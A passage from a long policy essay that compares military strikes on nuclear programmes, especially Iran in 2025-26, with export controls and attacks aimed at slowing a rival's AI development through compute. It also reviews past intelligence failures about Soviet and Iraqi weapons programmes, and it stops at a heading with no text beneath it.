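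Outsiders could estimate the damage from Stuxnet only because IAEA inspectors were still counting the centrifuges at Natanz. Iran did not expel them, perhaps because the Iranians took months to understand what had happened and nobody admitted responsibility. The sabotage disrupted inspections less than the bombing of 2025 did.

Iran responded more strongly to later attacks. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, attributes two of them to Israel, an explosion that wrecked a centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz in July 2020 and a drone strike on a parts factory at Karaj in June 2021. Iran repaired the Karaj factory and moved some of its work to Isfahan. It also announced that it would assemble centrifuges in tunnels under a peak near Natanz, which analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. In April 2021, two days after an explosion cut the power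 at Natanz, Iran said it would begin enriching uranium to 60%. It was negotiating with other governments at the time and may have wanted a bargaining chip anyway, but the sabotage gave it a reason to enrich further.

### Fuhrmann and Kreps's studies

After the strike on Syria, political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began a wider study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons, then tested statistically what made a state more likely to do either.

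Three things made an attack more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and opposed foreign policies. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation made little difference. FORRT's catalogue of replications has an entry titled *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which lists one attempt to rerun the analysis with the original data and code. The rerun gave the same estimate for earlier violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the link. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether the cases were well chosen.

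A 2011 study of 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly, and that wartime attacks did less. In the Second World War, for instance, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set production back by a few months. In 1991 many American bombs missed their targets in Iraq, and the United States did not know where some of the nuclear sites were.

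The result for peacetime strikes rests on little evidence. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) pointed out that there had been only two by then, on Osirak and the Syrian reactor. If Reiter's account of Osirak is right, only the Syrian strike supports the result.

Attackers also don't pick their targets at random, which creates what statisticians call a selection problem. Suppose 20 countries have nuclear programmes. Five each depend on a single reactor, and bombing it would delay the programme by three years. The other 15 have spread out their plants, and bombing them would delay the programme by three months. If attackers strike only the first group, the average delay in the historical record will be three years. The average for all 20 would be about 11 months, and an attack on a country with dispersed plants would gain only three months.

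Selection can also make attacks look less effective than they are. If states attack the governments they fear most, those governments may be the most determined to get a bomb, and many would expand their programmes whether or not anyone attacked them. Some of the growth in Iraq's programme after 1981 may have come from the same ambitions that led Israel to attack it, rather than from the attack itself. There are too few cases to tell statistically which bias is larger.

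In 2012 the pair also expected strikes on Iran to achieve little, because its plants were in several places, some might be secret, and its engineers could rebuild without much foreign help. They thought an attack was less likely than press coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries first did so in 2024, when they exchanged missile and air strikes, and a much larger attack followed in 2025.

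### The damage to Iran's programme

By June 2025 Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq or Syria had been. It had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges at three enrichment plants (Rauf 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. It would have needed months more to build a crude device, and a year or longer to build a warhead for a missile. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

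Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States joined on the night of 21 June, dropping 30,000-pound bombs that could reach deeply buried sites. Israel had no bombs of this kind.

| Site | What Iran did there | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Ran most of its centrifuges | Strikes destroyed the power supply and a pilot plant; two of the heavy bombs hit the underground halls |
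| Fordow | Made about 90% of its new 60% enriched uranium | Twelve heavy bombs hit the ventilation shafts; the IAEA expected very significant damage |
| Isfahan | Turned uranium into gas for centrifuges, and stored enriched uranium in tunnels | Strikes destroyed the surface plants and blocked the tunnel entrances |
| Karaj | Made centrifuge parts | Strikes destroyed the factory |

Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* treats this as a serious loss, because running centrifuges depends on practical skill that people can't learn from a manual. Grajewski (2025), in *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran*, thought Iran still had plenty of trained people. Both could be true, since a country may have many competent centrifuge engineers but only a few people who know how to build a warhead.

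President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Officials and analysts have since given very different estimates of how long the strikes delayed it. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects many of these estimates.

| Date | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked report | "Maybe a few months" |
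| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" before Iran could build a weapon |
| 29 June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Enrichment could resume within months |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | One to two years |
| November 2025 | Albright and colleagues | Enrichment "significantly set back" |
| September 2026 | Unnamed sources of The Jerusalem Post | Delayed by "some years in some ways" |

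The people making these estimates had different amounts of evidence, and some had a political interest in the answer. The leaked American report was a low-confidence assessment that came within days of the strikes. They were also estimating different things. Grossi was talking about how soon Iran could run some centrifuges again, while Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Iran would need years to rebuild all three main sites, so they could both have been right. The Arms Control Association points out that Iran would not have to rebuild all three sites to get close to a bomb again. A small hidden plant might be enough if Iran still had its 60% enriched uranium.

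The physical damage has lasted longer than the most pessimistic early estimates. Albright and colleagues studied satellite images taken up to November 2025 and found almost no rebuilding at Natanz or Fordow. The electrical equipment at Natanz was still in ruins. The centrifuges could not run without the plant's cooling units in place, and Iran had moved at least 19 of those units to different parts of the site, apparently to protect them from another attack. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant way or make centrifuges in large numbers.

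Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after another round of nuclear talks ended without a deal. Nuclear sites were among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, and no inspector has examined the damage.

The fullest later account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Jerusalem Post in September 2026. They mostly seem to reflect Israeli thinking. They said Iran was not running any centrifuges and had lost the great majority of them. But they also said a sizeable number had survived deep underground, and that a few hundred advanced machines could eventually produce enough uranium for a weapon. They considered the setback greater in many ways than the one Iran accepted under the 2015 deal.

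How the deal compares with the strikes depends on whether one counts enriched uranium or centrifuges. The deal removed most of Iran's enriched uranium but left it thousands of centrifuges, whereas the strikes destroyed most of the centrifuges but left the uranium. The raid on Osirak also left Iraq with the roughly 12 kilograms of highly enriched French fuel it already had. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to turn its reactor fuel into a bomb.

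### What inspectors can no longer see

Before the strikes, the IAEA carried out hundreds of inspections a year in Iran. Its last estimate of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), that figure is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but nobody outside Iran has checked the stockpile since.

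The uranium would also be easy to hide. Rauf calculates that it could fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long. Iran had warned in May 2025 that it would move its nuclear material if anyone attacked, and it told the IAEA during the strikes that it was taking "special measures". In November 2025 the agency still thought the uranium was at the three main sites, although Iran might have moved it within them. Much of it is probably in the tunnels at Isfahan, which are too deep for even the largest American bombs.

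Iran's parliament responded to the attack by suspending cooperation with the agency. It wanted guarantees that nobody would attack Iran's sites and scientists again, and recognition of a right to enrich uranium. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on a way to resume inspections, but the agreement collapsed within weeks, when Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions. By February 2026 Iran was calling normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", as AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported.

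The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors in November 2026. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The evidence that enrichment has stopped therefore comes from satellites and spies. It is good evidence about Natanz and Fordow, where a working plant would need power and cooling, but weak evidence about whether Iran has a small, undiscovered plant.

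Iran may have such a plant at Isfahan. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant there, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but then the bombing started. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

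Grajewski considered the collapse of monitoring perhaps the most significant long-term effect of the strikes, and the events of the next year and a half support her. Supporters of the strikes can rightly reply that inspectors had not seen everything before the war either. Iran had kept them out of its centrifuge workshops since 2021, so nobody knew how many spare machines it had. Israeli intelligence, meanwhile, had found individual scientists and the most important buildings at each site. But learning that a tunnel is important does not replace the work of an inspector, who can open a cylinder, measure what is inside and attach a seal.

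### Whether Iran now wants a bomb more

For years Iran stayed close to having a nuclear weapon without building one. That gave it some of the benefits of a bomb and, its leaders hoped, less of the danger. Grajewski wrote days after the June ceasefire that many in the Iranian elite had come to see this as a miscalculation, because it had alarmed Iran's enemies without deterring them. Some wanted to build a weapon, and the gap between them and the moderates was narrowing.

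Iran's actions since then are harder to interpret. Albright and colleagues saw extensive clean-up at three bombed sites that they associate with weapons work, where Iran may have been saving equipment or removing evidence. At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, Iran had nearly finished rebuilding a site that Israel destroyed in 2024, with a large chamber that could contain test explosions. But The Jerusalem Post's sources said in September 2026 that Iran had made no real progress in restoring its weapons facilities. Iran's parliament also stopped short of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

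After an attack, a government may want a bomb more and still decide not to build one, because it expects its enemies to find out and attack again. CSIS also pointed to a severe drought and the risk of unrest, which gave Tehran other uses for its money. If fear of another strike is holding Iran back, the attackers have to keep that threat believable for as long as Iran has the uranium.

The first couple of years after an attack can be misleading, as Iraq's case shows. By November 1982, 17 months after the raid on Osirak, Jafar had been back at work on a weapons programme for more than a year. Yet the raid would have looked like a complete success, because the reactor was in ruins, France had not rebuilt it, and inspectors had found no sign of a weapons programme. The same interval after the June 2025 strikes ended in November 2026.

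### How other countries responded

Attacks sometimes work partly by frightening off suppliers. France never rebuilt Osirak, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay for it. Fuhrmann and Kreps call this effect stigma, and expected it to matter less for Iran, which made most of its own equipment. But Iran depended heavily on imports for its uranium conversion plant, and the UN sanctions restored in September 2025 make those imports harder to obtain.

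Governments that fear an attack have also learned to protect their nuclear sites. Reiter argues that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all began to scatter and conceal theirs after 1981. Soviet intelligence taught the Iraqis to disguise factories and to build walls that would blow outwards, so that the rest of the building would survive a bomb. Iran later built Fordow inside a mountain to protect it from attack. The United States could still damage it, but only with its largest conventional bombs.

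The attacks' most far-reaching effect may be on inspections, although the evidence is still thin. Osirak and all three Iranian enrichment plants were under IAEA inspection when Israel attacked, and the agency's head in 1981 called the Osirak raid an attack on inspections. Allowing inspections did not protect Iran, but Syria was attacked too, despite its secrecy. No country has yet left the Non-Proliferation Treaty over the 2025 strikes, but a country that decided to hide more of its nuclear work would be unlikely to announce it.

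### What the apparent successes had in common

The attacks on Osirak and the Syrian reactor are the two that people most often call successes. They were similar in several ways, and the 2025 attacks on Iran differed from both.

| Condition | Osirak, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme depended on one site | Largely | Largely | No |
| Site had started working | No | No | Yes |
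| Country could replace it without foreign help | No | No | Mostly |
| Country already had material for a bomb | A small amount of reactor fuel | None known | Enough for about ten, after further enrichment |
| A later war stopped any recovery | Yes | Yes | Fighting resumed after eight months |

Both reactors were large, fixed and above ground, so Israel knew what to hit and could tell that it had succeeded. Neither country was about to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps noted in their 2011 study that attacks have been most effective when the threat was still distant, which is also when they are hardest to justify legally.

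The strikes on Iran did more physical damage than this pattern would predict. Israel and the United States had excellent intelligence, controlled the air and were willing to strike again. Such a campaign can make up for the lack of a single vulnerable site, at least for a time, but it requires repeated attacks on a country that cannot do comparable damage in return. Even so, the strikes on Iran did not destroy or recover the enriched uranium.

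## Whether a rival's AI could be stopped by denying it chips

Governments withheld nuclear supplies from one another long before anyone bombed a reactor. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters of nuclear equipment responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing to restrict their sales. American pressure also helped stop France from selling plutonium extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Pakistan instead built centrifuges, using designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had brought home from the Netherlands and parts that Pakistani agents bought from European companies. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

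Denial closed one of Pakistan's routes to a bomb and probably delayed the country, but did not stop it. Some governments and researchers hope to do at least as well with AI by controlling compute. They could refuse to sell chips to a rival or, as supporters of MAIM have in mind, threaten to destroy the chips it already has.

### How chips differ from uranium

People compare chips with uranium because both are scarce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that AI training and uranium enrichment both depend on inputs that are hard to produce, so whoever controls those inputs can limit what others make. Fewer companies can supply advanced chips than uranium. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of those, and one Dutch company sells the machines that print their finest features.

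A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing while data passes through it. A country can put a kilogram of enriched uranium into only one bomb, but it can train one model after another on the same chips, so chips it bought before a ban remain useful for years.

Chips are also harder to find because, unlike uranium and plutonium, they don't emit radiation that detectors can pick up at a border and inspectors can use to identify the material. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, and developers may be able to train one model across many such clusters. A hidden cluster's electricity use might reveal it, but chips' performance per watt is rising about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing would need about a tenth of the power after five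 years. Tracking chips from the factory onwards would therefore be better than searching for data centres.

The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb hardly changes, but the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how many of a set of known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various limits on compute. It concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that developers will eventually be able to surpass today's best models without big data centres.

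But better algorithms also help the country with more chips. A rival might match today's best models with modest hardware in a few years and still be well behind the best models of that time. Denying chips can only postpone the danger from a particular capability, such as help with making biological weapons, but it could be useful for longer to a government that mainly fears being overtaken.

The comparison with uranium fails most clearly once a model has been trained. A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers its developer adjusts during training, and anyone who obtains the file has the model. Three trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which would keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct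 parallel to the release of trained weights.

A country that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it, and far more chips to run it for millions of users or to put thousands of copies to work on research. It would also need chips to train the next model. Without much compute, it would have an excellent model but could use it much less than the owner could.

### A model of attacks on compute

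In July 2026 a researcher published a quantitative model of what would happen if one country destroyed much of another's compute. The model uses a forecast of how much compute the United States and China will have. In this forecast, China's share of the world's total falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack as its access to foreign chips shrinks. The model also uses a forecast of progress in algorithms, which depends partly on how much compute researchers have for experiments.

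Together these give a country's "effective compute", its computing power adjusted for how efficiently its developers can use it. The researcher chose an amount that might be enough for superintelligence. The delay is the difference between the dates at which a country would reach that amount with and without an attack.

| Scale of attack | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or the capacity to make new chips | Destroying data centres has little effect; stopping chip production delays a rival far more, but only if done early |
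| Medium | Both at once | The longest delay grows little, but later attacks remain effective |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

Extensive attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is no more than three years in any scenario.

Compute is growing so fast that most of what a country will have in two years does not exist yet. This is why these results are lower than one might expect, given that even a minimal attack could destroy 90% of a country's existing compute. A simpler calculation with made-up growth rates shows the effect. It assumes that an attack destroys 90% of all compute but new chips keep arriving on the original schedule.

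| Yearly growth in total compute | Time to regain the level before the attack | Delay in reaching the level planned for one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 19 months | 14 months |
| 2 times | 11 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 7 months | 3 months |

Attacking chip production avoids this problem, and in the July model it raises the longest possible delay nearly tenfold. But it works best years before anyone has built a dangerous system, because later the defender already has most of the chips it needs. A government would therefore have to act when it had the least evidence of danger, as with strikes on nuclear programmes.

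The defender can also pool its surviving chips. Suppose the leading AI company normally has 20% of a country's compute and uses 63% of that for research and the rest to serve customers. Its research then gets 12.6% of the national total. If an attack destroys 80% of the country's compute and the government gives the company 90% of what is left, all for research, the company's research gets 18% of the original total, more than before the attack.

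The 20% figure is invented, but the July model assumes the same division of compute between research and customers and the same 90% transfer. In that model, pooling almost cancels out a medium attack, and some minimal attacks leave the leading company with more compute for research than it would otherwise have had. Such a transfer would cut off businesses and the public from services they rely on. A government might do it only if it was convinced that it was in a race for survival, though an attack on its data centres could well convince it of that.

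Several assumptions strongly affect these estimates. The model assumes that the defender keeps building data centres at the planned rate, although private investors would be reluctant to pay for buildings that a foreign power had just shown it would bomb. If the government didn't replace their money, the delay would be longer. The delay would also be longer if AI contributed less to AI research than the model assumes, because algorithms would then improve more slowly on the surviving chips. But the model also assumes that most chips will stay concentrated in a few very large sites. A country that expected an attack could spread them out, and the attacker would then have to find and hit many more places.

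The model covers only attacks on compute, not cyberattacks that corrupt a training run or the loss of key researchers. Its results are still evidence against using missiles to maintain a permanent stalemate, because an attacker would have to keep destroying new data centres for as long as the rival was willing to build them. A delay of a year or two could be valuable if the two sides used it to negotiate limits, but bombing a country would make such talks harder to start. China would also damage its own chip supply if it attacked the factories that supply the United States, because it depends on many of the same ones.

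### CoCom and Soviet computers

Refusing to sell chips is much less dangerous than destroying them, and it has a long precedent in the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, which agreed on lists of restricted goods and could each veto an exception. CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

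The Soviet Union never caught up in computing. In the late 1960s its government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which gave it usable machines but kept it behind, since it could only copy what IBM had already built. Soviet agents also bought and stole Western chipmaking equipment. American intelligence estimated in a 1985 report that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6 years in about a decade.

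The remaining Soviet lag is only weak evidence that export controls worked. Soviet factories had little reason to innovate under central planning and might have fallen behind even without CoCom. Companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba used false paperwork to sell the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. A Norwegian firm supplied the tools' control systems. Western governments learned of the sale only after the machines had arrived. The Soviet Union also built thousands of nuclear missiles despite its poor computers.

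CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States would find it harder to isolate China in the same way. The Soviet bloc traded little with the West, whereas China is a huge customer for electronics and refines most of the rare earth metals used in them. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that Chinese controls on rare earths frightened the Trump administration into softening its technology policy.

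### Encryption in the 1990s

American controls on encryption show what can happen when the restricted product is software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government business. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) worried that foreigners would use it to hide from American eavesdropping.

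Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recounts that the NSA first tried to stop public funding for encryption research and then warned the organisers of an encryption conference that it would break arms-export rules. After a public outcry, the agency began talking to academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review. For the next two decades the government classified encryption products as munitions. Companies could export only weak versions, or versions that gave the authorities access to a spare key.

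Many exported programs used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a student at Berkeley found one of these keys in three and a half hours using a network of university computers. By then strong encryption had already spread abroad through PGP, a free program that the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released in 1991 and that soon appeared on foreign computers. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters also printed the program's code as a book, because the law treated books more leniently than software.

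A National Academies report concluded in 1996 that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and within a few years the government had removed most of the restrictions. Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, the people intelligence agencies worried about most, could still get it. American software companies also lost sales to foreign rivals. Some of the weak "export-grade" options remained in widely used software for years, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes that resulted from them.

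Model weights, like encryption software, are easy to copy. The Biden administration nevertheless tried to control them in January 2025 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

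The US government could also restrict the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A rule meant to deny a technology to foreigners had again hurt customers at home. Controls on American weights also can't restrict the Chinese models that anyone can already download.

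Vermeer concludes that governments can control physical goods more easily than knowledge or software. That supports restricting chips instead of model weights, as long as the most capable models need specialised chips. If people could one day build dangerous models on ordinary computers, controlling chips would become as difficult as controlling encryption.

### American chip controls since 2022

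The United States has changed its chip controls repeatedly, sometimes to close loopholes and sometimes to allow more trade. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls, though a very uneven one.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrictions on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
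| October 2023 | Restrictions extended to chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the first limits |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets out licensing for chips worldwide |
| May 2025 | Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Looser licensing opens the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
| November 2026 | Licences required for chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies |

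A researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called the early restrictions "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". But the controls depend on officials knowing where a chip goes after its sale, who uses it, and whether a forbidden buyer is renting it over the internet, and the rules give officials no way to find out.

Smugglers have taken advantage of this. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally the previous year, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The wide range reflects how little outsiders can see of the smuggling. Chinese companies could also use American chips in data centres abroad, without importing them. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, trained models this way.

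The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. A data centre or group of linked data centres needs a licence if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, while leading developers use clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

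The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that companies there will pass the chips on. American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers are fairly close behind American ones after four years of chip controls, which suggests that chips are not as decisive as uranium. The *South China Morning Post* had reported by July 2026 that the gap had narrowed, and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American policy as at a crossroads. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese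 company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", found that open-weight models were further behind in cyber abilities, which are among those that matter most to governments.

Critics of the controls can also point out that Chinese companies adapted well. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes. The controls may have pushed Chinese developers towards efficient models that people can run on their own machines, and these models then became popular abroad.

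Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that the leading Chinese companies were never really cut off. DeepSeek had Nvidia chips, and others rented them overseas or bought smuggled ones. The small gap may therefore reflect how much the controls leaked, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if they worked. A benchmark also measures only a country's best model, so it can miss a shortage of chips for running that model widely or doing many experiments at once.

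China cannot yet replace the missing chips itself. Bresnick reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produced. Zhipu AI, also called Z.AI, has trained a model on Chinese chips, so the obstacle is their quantity and quality more than basic ability. The Chinese government has told data centres to buy more than half their chips, and chip factories more than half their equipment, from Chinese producers.

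Opponents argue that export bans speed up this effort by giving Chinese manufacturers a protected market. Bresnick replies that the Chinese government already expects to lose access to American chips eventually and will subsidise its own industry whatever Washington does. This is plausible for government money, but a private Chinese company that can easily get Nvidia chips has less reason to spend its own money making Huawei's chips work well.

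China could also concentrate the chips it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will build clusters of more than 100,000 chips so that at least one Chinese company can nearly match American ones. Concentrating chips also offsets much of the damage in the July model, and an export ban gives a government more time to organise it.

Early signs from the November rule suggest that a tighter ban does hurt. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually released a major model every six months but expected to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. The sources also said that Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing its GLM-5.5 model, and that the new rule could delay the release into 2027.

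However, one source blamed part of Z.AI's delay on American companies' improved defenses against distillation rather than on chips. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Like the Soviet copying of IBM computers, this keeps a follower close to the leader at low cost, but the follower always has to wait for something to copy. The gap between Chinese and American models may therefore be small partly because American models were easy to copy, and if it widens, better protection against copying may be part of the reason.

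### What would show that denial works

Supporters of the controls should be able to predict what will happen in 2027. Moonshot's forecast offers one test, but the meaning of a longer interval between releases depends on how much each new model improves. If the interval grows from six months to twelve but each model is as good as it would have been on that date anyway, Moonshot's latest model will be only about three months older on average. If each model instead improves on the last by no more than before, Moonshot will progress at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year. The second result would be much better evidence that a lack of chips was holding it back.

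Comparing companies would help show whether a shortage of chips or better protection against distillation caused a slowdown. If chips are the main constraint, companies that relied heavily on overseas data centres should slow down most after February 2027, while those with large stocks at home should continue much as before. If all of them slow down together, better protection against distillation is a more likely explanation. Smuggled Nvidia chips should also become much more expensive in China if the controls are working, and cheaper if smugglers find new routes or Huawei's chips become good enough to replace them.

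The controls would seem to have failed if the gap stayed at a few months even after Chinese companies had clearly lost their overseas compute, or if Huawei's share of computing capacity rose quickly from its very low level. It would be hard to prove, however, that the controls had caused Huawei's rise.

Even Bresnick, who wants tighter controls, calls them "a delaying tactic", so even if they succeed, China could still build a powerful system eventually. To use the delay well, a government would need to know how far China had got, but the controls give Chinese companies good reason to hide how many chips they have.

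## Whether governments can know in time what a rival is building

A government that wants to stop a rival's project has to find out about it early enough to act. Since 1945, governments have missed real weapons programmes and believed in imaginary ones, sometimes in the same country.

### Soviet bombs and missiles

In July 1948 the head of the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September a CIA office was still circulating the old dates, although on 3 September an American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the explosion.

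Americans who wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it built a bomb had much less time than they thought. Analysts had expected a shortage of uranium to hold the Soviet Union back, but Soviet engineers found ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, gave them its design.

The patrol planes worked as intended. The US Air Force had fitted them with air filters to detect nuclear tests, and only a nuclear explosion could have produced the debris they caught. But a test is a very late warning, since a country that has carried one out already knows how to make a bomb.

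A decade later American intelligence made the opposite error. In early 1960 it forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. They could correct the mistake from satellite photographs because the missiles needed large launch sites served by railway lines.

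### Soviet biological weapons

Satellites were much less useful for detecting biological weapons programs. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon greatly expanded its biological weapons research. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and other medicines. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

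In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the site, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. Washington then damaged its credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" used in South-East Asia. Scientists who examined samples found that they were largely bee droppings.

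Western governments learned the programme's true size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. For most of two decades, American officials had suspected a violation that they could not prove. Many Soviet officials, meanwhile, wrongly believed that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons programme it had ended in 1969, and this helped them justify their own.

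### Iraq's hidden programme before 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts generally thought Iraq was at least five years from a bomb, unless it used its reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists hoped to have enough uranium within about three years. The US Air Force began the war with two nuclear sites on its target list, and UN inspectors later identified more than twenty.

Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with calutrons, huge machines that use magnets to separate isotopes. The United States had used them to make the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned them as inefficient, so analysts were not looking for them. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying the equipment away.

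Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons in the summer of 1991. It kept few records of this and continued to lie about its past work, especially on biological weapons. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. His defection led Iraq to admit much more. He also told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. Western officials often cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid things, but said much less about his claim that the weapons were gone.

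### What agencies claimed in 2002 and what investigators found

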